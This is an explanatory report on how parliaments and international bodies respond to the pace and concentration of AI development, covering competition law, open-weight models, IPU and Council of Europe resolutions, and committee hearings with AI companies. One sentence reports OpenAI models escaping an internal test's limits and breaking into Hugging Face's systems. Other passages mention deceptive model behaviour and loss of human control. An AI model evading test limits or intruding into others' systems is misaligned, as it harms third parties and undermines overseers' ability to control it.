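Competition law is the usual first suggestion. The Council of Europe's Assembly asked states for antitrust laws that would "prevent oligopoly formation". Such laws let an authority block a merger, punish a dominant company for shutting out rivals, or set rules for how it must treat them. In Britain, a 2024 Act allows the Competition and Markets Authority to give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity and then impose rules of conduct on it. In its first such case, the authority took nearly nine months to designate Google in search, and it had not yet imposed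 any rules. For AI, an authority could examine deals between cloud companies and model developers, such as Microsoft's backing of OpenAI. But competition law deals mainly with misconduct and mergers, and a company that leads because it spent tens of billions of dollars on data centres may have done nothing unlawful.

With public compute, the state buys chips and gives time on them to researchers and small companies that cannot spend on that scale. The Lords committee supported this and wanted fair terms of access, but doubted that Britain could afford to keep up. The government had promised £900 million in March 2023 for a very large supercomputer and a pool of AI computing, and another £500 million that November. Microsoft alone was putting £2.5 billion into British data centres over three years. The Labour government that took office in 2024 cancelled the supercomputer planned for Edinburgh,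 although a minister told peers that it was separate from computing for AI. The government has since invested in a new one there, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Public machines on this scale won't produce a rival to the leading American models, but they can support people who test those models and have no commercial reason to approve of them, which matters more for oversight.

Governments could also encourage open models, as the Assembly recommended when it asked states to promote "open-source environments". A public body might pay for shared datasets and tools, or release the models it commissions. Open models make small companies less reliant on large developers. They also reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, because no government can withdraw a copy that a hospital has already downloaded, though it could restrict the next version. Open weights do less to make private knowledge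 public, because people cannot learn from the trained parameters what data the developer used. For this reason, the Lords committee thought "open source" a disputed term.

Procurement, the rules under which public bodies buy, gives a government some bargaining power. The Lords committee considered three ways to obtain a language model for the public sector. Buying a commercial product would be quick and cheap, but would leave ministers dependent on the seller, with little oversight of its safeguards. Building a model from scratch would give the most control but carry the most risk. The middle course was to commission a developer to build a model to the government's safety and ethical standards, with a licence to run it on the government's own secure machines. At that time, Epoch AI estimated that renting enough compute to train a model would cost $40 million to $100 million. Purchase terms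 can also require a seller to disclose test results, which ministers can then share with members.

Transparency about lobbying exposes companies' influence to criticism. The Lords committee made proposals on conflicts of interest, and the Assembly asked states to define clear frameworks for their dealings with the largest technology companies so that others could scrutinise the companies' influence. Publishing meetings and interests is easy, and the British department's disclosures show that ministers will sometimes accept it. But it would not give officials the expertise they lack, so they would keep asking the same companies for advice, though more openly.

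The most ambitious remedy is to build a domestic AI industry. After the committee had finished its draft, the Assembly's members added a paragraph that describes European AI technology and infrastructure as essential to "democratic security and autonomy" and asks states to prevent dependence on foreign or private providers. The British government has set up an AI sovereignty fund. The technology secretary told MPs in July 2026 that she would like sovereign capability in frontier models, chips and compute, according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee*. Ministers have declined, on national security grounds, to publish a list of the capabilities Britain should own. The science committee wants an overarching plan instead, as Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) reports.

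No European country can become fully independent in AI in the near future, since even a British model trained on Nvidia chips would rely on American export policy and Taiwanese factories. A national champion could also gain too much influence over its own government, because ministers who had put public money into the company and promised jobs from it would have reason to spare it from strict rules.

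### Open-weight models and the problem of recall

The Commons business committee listed weak safeguards for models "whose release cannot be reversed" as one of ten gaps in British protection. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight models, points out that the developer of such a model cannot cut off criminals who have downloaded it, and that users can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

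Dangerous abilities soon spread from closed AI models to open ones. The AI Security Institute found the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). At that rate, open models with the hacking skills that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos in April 2026 would have been available for download between August and November. Mythos was ahead of the trend, so the delay may be longer. A few months give defenders time to repair their software, but are barely enough for a parliament to begin an inquiry.

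Supporters of open weights reply that restrictions have drawbacks too. In 2024 the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, set out the arguments that limits on publishing weights would make advanced models less transparent, hamper research on safety and bias, and perhaps push investment and talent towards more permissive countries. Closed models have also caused serious incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's models got round the limits of an internal test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. A British ban on releasing open-weight models would also fall on developers who make few of them, because most of the leading ones are Chinese.

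Neither side in the debate over open models is right on every point, but they are arguing about different models. Most of the benefits come from models that are cheap, adaptable and good enough, while the gravest dangers come from new abilities in the next release. Viscount Camrose, then the British minister for AI, told the Lords inquiry that the government would be "very much in favour" of open models if they could be frozen as they were, but that he worried about the next generation.

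Rules could be based on what a model can do. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiered release, in which the results of safety assessments determine how openly a developer may publish a model. A writer for Tech Policy Press argues that developers should have to reduce a model's risks whether or not they publish its weights. Either scheme needs a body with the power to test models before release and forbid publication, and Britain doesn't have one. Foreign developers can also ignore such rules, which no national parliament can fix by itself.

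### Do safety rules protect the biggest companies?

The second dispute is about the cost of complying with regulation. Suppose a law requires independent tests that cost £5 million for each new model. A company that takes in billions of pounds a quarter can easily pay for them, but a start-up with £10 million in the bank may give up. The large company would then have fewer rivals because of a law that members passed to restrain it.

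Suspicion grows when large AI companies themselves ask for regulation. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory safety requirements on frontier developers, including independent assessments, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. At the time, cheap open-weight models were threatening its business. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many views on AI safety are "very genuinely held" but that commercial considerations matter a good deal. He thinks companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have little to protect their position and are "definitely vulnerable". Stowell made a similar point to peers in 2024, saying her committee had learned to ask where each warning about existential risk came from so that it did not accidentally help to concentrate power.

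The usual reply is to put the duties only on the largest developers. OpenAI proposed this, and Stowell asked ministers to promise that any tests would apply only to "the largest and riskiest models". The fact that a company stands to gain from a rule is also poor evidence that the rule is wrong. The Lords committee distrusted the industry's influence but still wanted mandatory tests for high-risk models, because it thought relying on a few firms' voluntary commitments would be naive.

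An exemption for small companies works only while danger increases with size, which is becoming less certain. Stanford HAI describes an open model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, that matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to more careful selection of its training data. These benchmarks don't show that it matches Grok 4's most dangerous abilities, but a threshold based on size would probably miss some models that deserve testing. A threshold based on ability would catch them, but it would also impose the cost of testing on small companies and developers of open models. If a government institute did the testing free of charge, the start-up would lose time but not its £5 million.

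The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a bargain instead. The leading American developers want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate on security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The institute, a free-market think tank, would grant this protection only to companies that agreed to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators had judged each one safe to release. The public would get more competition in return for letting the companies cooperate. The institute admits that the models would have to be good enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and no threat to the companies' trade secrets, and that few models may meet all three conditions.

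## What have international parliamentary bodies asked their members to do?

A national parliament can make rules only for its own territory, but the leading AI companies operate almost everywhere. Members of parliament have therefore also tried to agree on common requests through the IPU, the Kuala Lumpur conference and the Council of Europe's Assembly. These requests are not binding, but they show what legislators from very different countries will support together, and the surviving drafts show which ideas were dropped.

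### What did delegations change in the IPU's resolution?

The two rapporteurs for the IPU's 2024 resolution, Michelle Rempel Garner of Canada and Neema Lugangira of Tanzania, submitted a draft with nine requests on 25 July. By 10 October, 26 national delegations had proposed 25 pages of amendments, and the text that the Assembly adopted a week later contained 25 requests.

The rapporteurs' IPU draft called on parliaments to "quickly develop" strong legal frameworks, "urgently review" existing laws for loopholes, and make sure that their policies kept pace with the technology. The final text changed all three requests. It calls on parliaments to "adopt or maintain" legal frameworks, which was Switzerland's wording, so a parliament that already has some can comply by leaving them alone. India's alternative, that parliaments should "show urgency", was not adopted. The review of existing laws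 became a priority instead of an urgent task, and policies have only to "evolve in line with" advances in AI. The phrase "keep pace" now appears in the request for training members, as Sweden suggested.

At the same time, the delegations described the problem more strongly. South Africa had "rapid" added before "advancements", and Thailand added a mention of countries that struggle to keep up. The text kept the rapporteurs' concern about the slow pace of global rule-making, although Azerbaijan had wanted only to note that pace. So the members agreed that AI was moving fast but asked themselves to act with less urgency. This is defensible, because EU countries already had the AI Act by October 2024 and mainly needed to maintain it, and a parliament with few legal staff may write a bad law if it rushes.

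The draft had one sentence on concentration, which expressed alarm that big technology companies had lobbied for rules that suited them. According to the list of amendments the IPU circulated, South Korea wanted to limit this criticism to "certain" companies, and India wanted to replace it with a line about companies working together on trustworthy AI. The Assembly adopted neither proposal and made the sentence harsher, adding wording from Germany about companies' control over training data and from Thailand about the manipulation of personal data and unethical marketing.

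Delegations could not agree to criticise countries as well as companies. Sweden proposed naming "totalitarian states" alongside lobbyists, Iran wanted a paragraph against "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", and Russia wanted one against sanctions on the supply of AI systems. All three amendments failed. The final text kept a German proposal that parliaments should oppose "decoupling", the separation of datasets and AI models into rival national blocs.

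The stronger complaint about companies did not lead to stronger requests. None of the 25 requests in the adopted IPU resolution mentions competition law, computing power or rules on lobbying. The closest is a Bahraini proposal for standards requiring companies to disclose how they use data and how their AI systems reach decisions. France had recommended new regulatory bodies to supervise AI development, but the final text omits that paragraph. It notes the need for independent research but leaves out Sweden's proposed wording, "without political or commercial interests or biases". The need for unanimity probably explains these omissions, since Germany, India, Iran and Russia all had to accept the text.

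The US Congress has authority over most of the companies that alarmed the delegations, but it does not belong to the IPU. It therefore took no part in the vote and is not required to report back.

### From passing laws to training members

In April 2025 the IPU set aside a morning of its assembly in Tashkent for members to discuss progress on its 2024 resolution, according to the IPU's *Follow-up on implementation of the 2024 resolution* (2025). The larger effort was a conference in Kuala Lumpur that November, which the Malaysian parliament convened with the IPU, UNDP and the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association, whose members are 180 national, state and provincial parliaments, according to the IPU (2025). The conference's declaration has less authority than the resolution, because parliamentary staff took part as well as members and no national delegation made commitments on behalf of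 its parliament.

The participants wrote in the IPU declaration that they "do not accept the concentration of power" in a few hands. They also wanted governments and companies to agree quickly on safety measures and on "red lines", meaning things that nobody may build or use AI to do.

Their 13 recommendations are much milder, and none deals with the power of AI companies. Several would have parliaments build their own knowledge by assessing their readiness for AI, training members and staff continuously, finding outside experts to brief committees, and exchanging experience with other parliaments. Others concern ordinary oversight, such as checking the government's progress on its national AI strategy and holding inquiries into gender bias. The strongest recommendation is to create or strengthen parliamentary bodies that scrutinise the development, deployment and effects of AI.

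The participants asked for less on legislation than the IPU had a year earlier, and a parliament could carry out all 13 recommendations without passing an AI law. They asked parliaments to make an initial assessment of their laws on data protection, privacy, discrimination and cybersecurity, and to identify where these "may need to be strengthened". They also asked political parties to agree on rules for AI in election campaigns, with regulation "where appropriate".

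The last recommendation is a shared AI platform to help members with casework, scrutiny and drafting bills. It could be very useful to a small legislature with only a few researchers. But the participants did not decide whose model it would run on, and a platform built on one company's model would make dozens of parliaments dependent on a firm they are supposed to oversee.

They also set deadlines, which is unusual in such texts. All parliaments were to send a progress update by 1 June 2026, and the organisers were to publish a status report by 1 August. In November 2026, the IPU's main page on AI, *Artificial intelligence*, did not list the status report among its latest publications, though the organisers may have published it elsewhere.

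Six weeks before the first of those deadlines, the IPU's Standing Committee on Democracy and Human Rights had adopted its April 2026 motion in Istanbul. The committee made four requests of member parliaments:

- carry out the Kuala Lumpur recommendations, starting with whatever is most urgent nationally;
- name members and staff to take part in exchanges with other parliaments;
- take part in international negotiations on AI, including at the UN;
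- give members and staff independent expertise and continuous training.

None of these requests is for a law, except through the older texts to which the first refers. In 18 months the emphasis had moved from legal frameworks to skills. In the IPU motion, the committee explained that many parliaments face "significant capacity challenges". *Parliamentary oversight of AI*, the IPU's notice for a webinar on the subject, also reported that most of the parliaments active on AI had not yet decided how to organise the work. Training is a sensible first step for them. But members lose their seats and models change, so training has to continue, and a parliament could spend years preparing to legislate.

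At least one request from 2024 led to a concrete result. Romania had wanted the IPU to seek a parliamentary voice in the UN's planned Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the adopted resolution invited the IPU more generally to look for ways to take part in such processes. When the Dialogue first met, in Geneva in July 2026, the IPU co-hosted a session on parliamentary oversight (IPU, 2026). Because it was a side event, members could make their case to the negotiators but could not take part in the negotiations.

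### What has the IPU published since?

Some of the IPU's strongest language comes from its officials, and members have not voted on it. Martin Chungong, then its Secretary General, wrote in February 2026 that power over AI was "concentrating fast". He pointed out that a handful of technology companies were worth more than the stock markets of major industrialised countries, while millions of people in poorer countries earned a pittance labelling data for them. He concluded in *AI is a question of power* that voluntary pledges and industry self-regulation were not enough.

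The IPU published two more articles in the autumn, after Anda Filip had succeeded Chungong. The first, on 29 September, was an opinion piece titled *AI urgently requires democratic leadership*. The second, on 22 October, was about strengthening democratic oversight against threats ranging from cyberattacks to election interference. *Region*, a news page of the IPU's British group (BGIPU), quotes the IPU as warning that the pace of AI and its concentration among a few global actors are together "one of the defining policy challenges of the moment for democratic institutions".

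The September article, the brief and a webinar are part of a campaign on extreme risks. IPU's *Extreme risks from AI*, the notice for the webinar, names four dangers: AI that can carry out cyberattacks, including on nuclear command systems; AI that helps non-experts make biological or chemical weapons; manipulation on a scale that could undermine democracy; and loss of human control over highly autonomous systems. The case for involving parliaments is that experts can estimate a risk, but elected members ought to decide how much risk a society should accept, because that is a political judgement. This is a better argument than the claim that parliaments understand the technology, because it holds even if members need a lot of help with the technical evidence.

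The argument assumes that somebody has given members an honest estimate of the risk, but the companies hold much of the evidence needed to make one. The webinar's speakers included Lori Trahan, a member of the US House of Representatives, and Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act. Legislators like these can turn such a judgement into binding law, which the IPU cannot do.

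### The Council of Europe's Assembly and the AI treaty

The Council of Europe's Assembly took up AI before the IPU did. In October 2020 it adopted a series of resolutions and recommendations. Bergamini was also the rapporteur for one of these, on the democratic governance of AI. The texts shared an appendix listing five ethical principles: transparency, justice and fairness, responsibility, safety and security, and privacy.

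In May 2024 the Council of Europe's governments adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI. Government experts had been studying the idea since 2019, so the Council's Parliamentary Assembly was only partly responsible for the treaty. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators. Countries that join must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life.

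The treaty is fairly well suited to the fast pace of AI development because it defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. This definition covers chatbots, programs for sorting benefit claims and probably most systems not yet invented. The treaty does less about the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries. Article 3 requires states to apply the treaty's obligations to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, states may either apply the same obligations or deal with the risks by other suitable means. The treaty also excludes national defence.

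Lithuania, France, Romania and Germany each tried and failed to have the Convention named in the IPU's resolution. The Convention had still not come into force when Bergamini's committee unanimously adopted its draft resolution on 20 May 2026. The Assembly added the paragraph on preventing dependence on foreign or private providers to the draft, and passed the resolution by a large majority that June.

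The draft's requests run from paragraph 15 to paragraph 22. Paragraph 15 contains the principle on which the rest depends, that democratic oversight must continue "throughout the entire lifecycle of AI systems". In paragraph 16 the committee urged states to ratify the Convention. Paragraph 17 is a list of 14 measures, among them:

- assessing and reducing the risks of each AI system from development onwards;
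- holding developers and social media platforms accountable for harm, with redress that victims can easily obtain;
- compulsory fact-checking and watermarking of content on social media;
- research into the effects of new AI technologies, so that states can respond in time;
- competition laws and clear rules for governments' dealings with the largest technology companies.

The committee also wanted states to consider red lines for certain technologies and a moratorium on "super AI". It asked them to consider regulating AI for national security and defence too, since the Convention does not cover those uses.

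In paragraph 18 the committee suggested using AI to run large public consultations and to find and remove malicious content. In paragraph 19 it proposed a programme for European independence in AI, with money for data centres, chip production and start-ups, efforts to keep talented staff, and "sandboxes", closed environments in which developers can stress-test new tools. In paragraph 20 it appealed to all states to consider a multilateral body devoted solely to overseeing AI, and in paragraph 21 it asked companies to cooperate in good faith.

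Only paragraph 22 concerns national parliaments. The committee encouraged them to make AI a priority, debate its uses as well as its regulation, and perhaps set up permanent AI committees. The other requests are for governments or companies. Bergamini's committee proposed a resolution with no accompanying recommendation, so the 46 governments do not have to reply jointly. Whether those requests have any effect therefore depends mostly on the Assembly's members, who would have to question their own ministers at home.

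Some of the resolution's requests conflict, so a government could claim to be following it with either strict rules or hardly any. States are to consider regulating all new AI technologies "while at the same time eliminating the barriers to innovation in Europe". They are to assess risks at every stage, but also to streamline regulation and encourage "greater tolerance of controlled risk-taking".

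### Which requests answer which complaint?

The table groups the main requests by the action a country would take and by whether they address complaints about the pace of AI development, its concentration, or neither.

| Request | Type | Where it appears | Complaint it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review existing laws for gaps | Law | IPU 2024, Kuala Lumpur 2025 | Pace |
| Assess risks throughout a system's life | Law | Council of Europe 2026 | Pace |
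| Make companies disclose their use of data | Law | IPU 2024 | Concentration |
| Use competition law to prevent oligopoly | Law | Council of Europe 2026 | Concentration |
| Prevent intimate deepfakes | Law | IPU 2024 | Neither |
| Set up specialised parliamentary bodies | Institution | IPU 2024, Kuala Lumpur 2025, Council of Europe 2026 | Pace |
| Build European data centres and chip production | Institution | Council of Europe 2026 | Concentration |
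| Train members and staff continuously | Skill | IPU 2024, Kuala Lumpur 2025, IPU 2026 | Pace |
| Give members independent expertise | Skill | IPU 2026 | Concentration |
| Teach the public about AI and the media | Skill | Council of Europe 2026 | Neither |
| Agree on red lines | International agreement | Kuala Lumpur 2025 | Pace |
| Give poorer countries an equal voice | International agreement | IPU 2024, Kuala Lumpur 2025 | Concentration |
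| Create a world body to oversee AI | International agreement | Council of Europe 2026 | Concentration |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Red lines count as a response to pace because a ban, such as one on AI that helps make nerve agents, applies to next year's models as well as this year's. Independent expertise counts as a response to concentration because it gives members a source of advice other than the companies. A world body could in principle oversee a company in every country where it operates.

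The recommendations that address the speed of AI development mostly help members learn faster or review old laws. None would shorten the time a parliament takes to legislate. Members did not recommend that every AI law include a review date or a simplified procedure for updating definitions, the kind of self-correcting law that Marchant thought necessary. They also did not ask for a regulator with the power to hold back a model until it has passed tests. The French amendment that the IPU dropped in 2024 perhaps came closest.

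The Council of Europe's Assembly has responded most fully to the concentration of AI development, probably because its membership differs from that of the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU). The Assembly's members share a concern about American and Chinese companies, and many have had working competition authorities for decades. The IPU's members include countries that want more AI investment from those companies and others whose main complaint is being cut off from the technology.

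Many of the requests address neither the speed of AI development nor its concentration, but they are no less useful for that. Intimate deepfakes harm people now, and a parliament can criminalize them without knowing anything about frontier models. That may be one reason laws against them are common.

### How many parliaments have acted?

The IPU's register gives the only worldwide count of parliamentary action on AI. It listed 37 parliaments in June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #17 AI Regulation Insights From Parliaments*, more than 60 in early 2026, and 68 in May 2026. The IPU counts 189 national parliaments, so a little over a third appear in the register.

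IPU staff compile the data from information that parliaments supply, and update it each month. They first assembled it in February 2025 and have added countries since, so some of the increase must come from the IPU learning about activity that was already under way. A parliament that has held an important inquiry but hasn't told the IPU may be missing.

Only five of the register's first 14 alphabetical entries, from Algeria to Cyprus, include a new law passed by a parliament. Four of those countries legislated against digital crimes or deepfakes, and the fifth, Austria, set up its advice centre. None of the five made rules for training or testing frontier models. The other nine entries are bills, inquiries, seminars and debates.

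The register understates how much AI regulation EU countries have. The AI Act already applies in all member states, and the IPU notes that this reduces the need for national laws. An EU parliament with a short entry may therefore sit in a country with some of the strictest AI rules in the world. China's entry has a different problem, because government agencies, not the legislature, jointly issued its main rules on generative AI.

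Entries can also go out of date. In May 2026, Canada's entry still listed Bill C-27, which contained the government's proposed AI act, as under discussion in a House of Commons committee. The bill died in January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued.

The register also cannot show whether the international texts made any difference. Bahrain's upper house and Austria's parliament had acted before the IPU adopted its resolution. To measure the resolution's influence, the IPU would need to know which parliaments debated it, which governments received it and what they did next. Its members already have a duty to report this, and the Kuala Lumpur updates were meant to gather much the same information.

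## Which tools can members use to scrutinise AI companies and governments?

Members can start overseeing AI without a new law, because most parliaments can already question ministers, call witnesses, check public spending and ask experts for advice. How much they learn depends on who holds the information. Ministers have to account to parliament for what they do, but an AI company in California usually does not.

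### One committee for AI or several?

Committees do most of the scrutiny, and in many parliaments each one monitors a single ministry. South Africa's parliament oversees AI through its ordinary committee on communications and digital technologies. Its chair, Khusela Sangoni, told an IPU webinar in May 2026 that the committee had found gaps in the country's laws on personal information and cybercrime, which were not written with biased algorithms or automated decisions in mind. She said the committee had also followed the government's draft AI policy. The government withdrew the draft after public comments, including the observation that AI had written parts of it.

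A committee that oversees one ministry already knows its officials, regulators and laws. But hospitals, courts and banks also use AI, and the committees responsible for them may each have to learn the technology from the beginning. Frontier models are even harder to assign to a committee because they don't fall under any one ministry.

A dedicated committee can follow AI through every department, as Ireland's does. Mexico and Türkiye also have special AI committees, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *The role of parliaments in shaping our digital future*. Australia's Senate set up a committee in 2024 that took evidence on high-risk AI, workers' rights and the environment. Members of such a committee build up expertise, but parliament can lose it when the mandate ends. A dedicated committee has no more power over a company than any other committee, so setting one up matters more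 for overseeing governments than developers.

### How an inquiry works

A committee can hold an inquiry into a subject of its own choosing without a minister's permission. A House of Commons committee usually starts by publishing its questions and inviting written evidence, which anyone may send. This is a good way to hear from academics, small companies and people harmed by automated decisions. The committee then questions selected witnesses in public. In January 2026, for example, the Joint Committee on Human Rights heard from the head of Locai Labs, an AI company, together with a research director from LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI.

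Committees often question ministers last, so that members can put the other evidence to them. *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) is the transcript of a Business and Trade Committee inquiry whose final panel, in July 2026, was three ministers. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, asked how Britain could rely less on the United States, which had recently delayed British access to some advanced models. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said the government would secure enough chips now, find more suppliers and build up selected British technologies. He said it was not trying to spend a huge amount of public money on a frontier language model. Members can learn a lot about a government's plans from questions like Byrne's, but little about what a model can do, because ministers may not know.

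The committee then agrees a report and the government replies. The process can take a long time. The science committee's inquiry into AI governance ran from 20 October 2022 to 28 May 2024, according to the UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2023). ChatGPT came out less than six weeks after the inquiry began. A general election followed about five weeks after the inquiry ended, so a new government inherited the recommendations.

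Byrne's committee, now called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, is trying a different method. In October 2026 it opened an inquiry with no fixed end (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). It will call for evidence on one narrow subject at a time, publish short reports and check whether ministers and companies keep their promises. Its first report came out on 18 November, 36 days after the first hearing. The organisers of the Kuala Lumpur conference had also suggested that parliaments track their recommendations systematically.

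An inquiry is useful even when members are not ready to legislate. At the IPU webinar, the Kenyan member Ali Ahmed asked how a parliament could avoid legislating too early, while the technology was still changing, or too late. Part of the answer was to hold inquiries in the meantime and use the evidence in a later bill.

### Questions to ministers

A written question is the easiest tool to use. Any British MP or peer can submit one, and the relevant department publishes its answer. In October 2025 a member asked about requiring companies to submit advanced AI for testing before release. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan answered eight days later that the AI Security Institute tested models in voluntary collaboration with developers and had tested more than 30.

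Ministers can also decline to give details. In January 2026 a member asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan replied that the government did not give a "running commentary" on the models being tested. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the science committee had already found in May 2024 that the institute could not test some developers' models before release, and had asked the next government to name any developer that refused access.

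Committee chairs can get more information by writing letters. In September 2026 Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to Byrne that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but had not tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had said that nobody outside the United States had access to that model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* quotes the letter, which contained much the same kind of information the minister had withheld in January.

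Some letters get less informative replies. When Byrne asked Narayan about the government's approach to AI regulation that month, the minister replied within a week. Narayan (2026) confirmed that he had not sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject, enclosed a newspaper article he had written, and said that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

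Members can also question the Prime Minister in person. When Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised Anthropic's decision to withhold its model, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, agreed that AI posed risks to national security but added that it could also make the country safer, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. On 30 November Burnham faced a longer session before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other committees. He revealed that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, and read out passages he had chosen from a letter by the AI Security Institute. The institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, as LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reported.

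### Calling companies to give evidence

A committee can also write to companies. In September 2025 the Treasury Committee sent questions to six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, about their role in British finance. The questions covered preparations for system failures and contacts with regulators, according to City AM's *UK Treasury questions OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta over AI in financial services*. The Treasury Committee (2025) published the replies on 9 October. Letters suit factual questions that take time to look up, but a company can draft its answers carefully and members cannot interrupt with a follow-up.

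Commons committees normally invite witnesses to public hearings, but they also have a formal power to summon people and demand documents. The culture committee's 2018 inquiry into disinformation showed both the power and its limits. Dominic Cummings, who had run the official campaign to leave the EU, refused to appear. The House, which has not fined anyone since 1666, admonished him in 2019, and a few months later he became the Prime Minister's chief adviser. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who was in California, declined the committee's invitations. But when the founder of an American software company visited London with internal Facebook documents, the committee ordered him to hand them over, and he did.

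A summons can therefore reach an AI company's staff in London, though they may be policy staff without the test results. It has little effect on managers in San Francisco or on a Chinese developer with no British office. A Commons committee also cannot summon members of either House, including Lord Booth-Smith, Anthropic's head of policy for Europe.

American legislatures can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to appear or produce documents, and courts can enforce them. Julie Menin, Speaker of New York City Council, said in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to testify to the Council on 5 October 2026 only after it threatened subpoenas. Meta had already agreed to come. SpaceX's AI division stayed away despite a subpoena.

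The witnesses spoke under oath, so they could have been prosecuted for lying. Menin asked the companies to promise not to release a model that failed an internal test or an assessment by somebody they had not chosen. OpenAI's witness, Morgan Dwyer, said the company would not release models that it did not consider safe, according to ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026). That was a weaker promise, because OpenAI would still decide whether its models were safe. Menin concluded that none of the four could quantify the risk of a catastrophe. Google's witness said there was not yet enough rigorous science to give precise probabilities. If that is true, putting witnesses under oath could not have produced them.

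### The Commons hearing of October 2026

Eight days later, representatives of the same four companies appeared before Byrne's committee. On 22 September, the committee had sent them ten questions about compulsory testing, the AI Security Institute's access to models and training data, and the personal liability of executives who approve a release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed further possible questions about reporting deceptive behaviour by models and about competition that might weaken safety.

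The hearing had three panels of about an hour each (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *AI adoption, safety and governance*, 2026). MPs questioned four AI researchers, including former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, then the companies, and then the director of the AI Security Institute and two senior officials. This order let MPs put the researchers' criticisms to the companies straight away.

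Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over safety, told MPs that the industry's tolerance of risk was "catastrophically high". He said he had felt pressure to soften his public statements and that the company had stopped some internal research and forecasts from being published. Koopman (2026), in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*, also reported that Steven Adler described resistance inside OpenAI to calling its technology dangerous. Adler acknowledged that the culture might have changed since he left in late 2024. Former employees can describe things that companies would not volunteer, but their knowledge goes out of date. Parliamentary privilege protects their evidence from lawsuits in British courts, though not necessarily in American ones.

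The companies then disagreed in public about whether Britain needed a law. Booth-Smith said that safety rules should be mandatory. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI wanted some compulsory elements, starting with incident reporting. Owen Larter of Google DeepMind preferred to talk about standards, while Rob Sherman of Meta pointed out that Britain already had regulators for particular sectors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). Byrne told Wired that he had wanted to expose these differences and show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. He had therefore largely made up his mind, but the companies did disagree with one another.

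OpenAI's Duff Gordon said the company had abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not refuse enough requests and had not progressed enough in alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reported that he offered this as evidence that OpenAI took safety seriously. Booth-Smith said that Anthropic thought its deployed models were safe but was still learning how people used them.

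MPs had no way to check either statement during the hearing. To do so, they would have needed Astra's test results, the standard it missed, and the results for the models OpenAI did release. They also could not examine models still in development. Four companies shared an hour, so each had about 15 minutes.

The most useful exchange may have been about switching models off. In November 2023 Baroness Stowell asked Sherman and Larter, who then worked for Microsoft, whether their companies could recall an unsafe model. PC Gamer's *Microsoft and Meta bosses were asked outright by a UK government committee* reported that Sherman talked about precautions before release and Larter did not respond. OpenAI and Anthropic answered more clearly in October 2026. Both said they would act on a warning from the intelligence services or the AI Security Institute, and Anthropic said it would withdraw a model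 if the evidence was convincing. But TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reported that they do not always control models that other companies host, so members learned that even a willing developer might be unable to stop its own model everywhere.

De Zoete said that his institute did not certify models or approve or reject them. It had no means of stopping a release it considered dangerous. Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, confirmed that the whole system was voluntary "at the moment", Infobae reported. These admissions needed no technical checking because the officials were describing their own jobs. They helped the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argue for a law in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

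### Experts who work for parliament

Members can judge technical evidence better if they have their own advisers. A technology assessment office studies new technologies for a parliament and explains the choices they present. It does not work for ministers or companies.

The best-known parliamentary office for assessing technology was the US Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972. Its governing board had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. A full study often took about two years. In 1995 a new Republican majority cut off the office's funding of roughly $20 million a year, arguing that Congress could get the same advice elsewhere. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, has since taken on some technology assessments, including studies of generative AI.

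European offices work in different ways:

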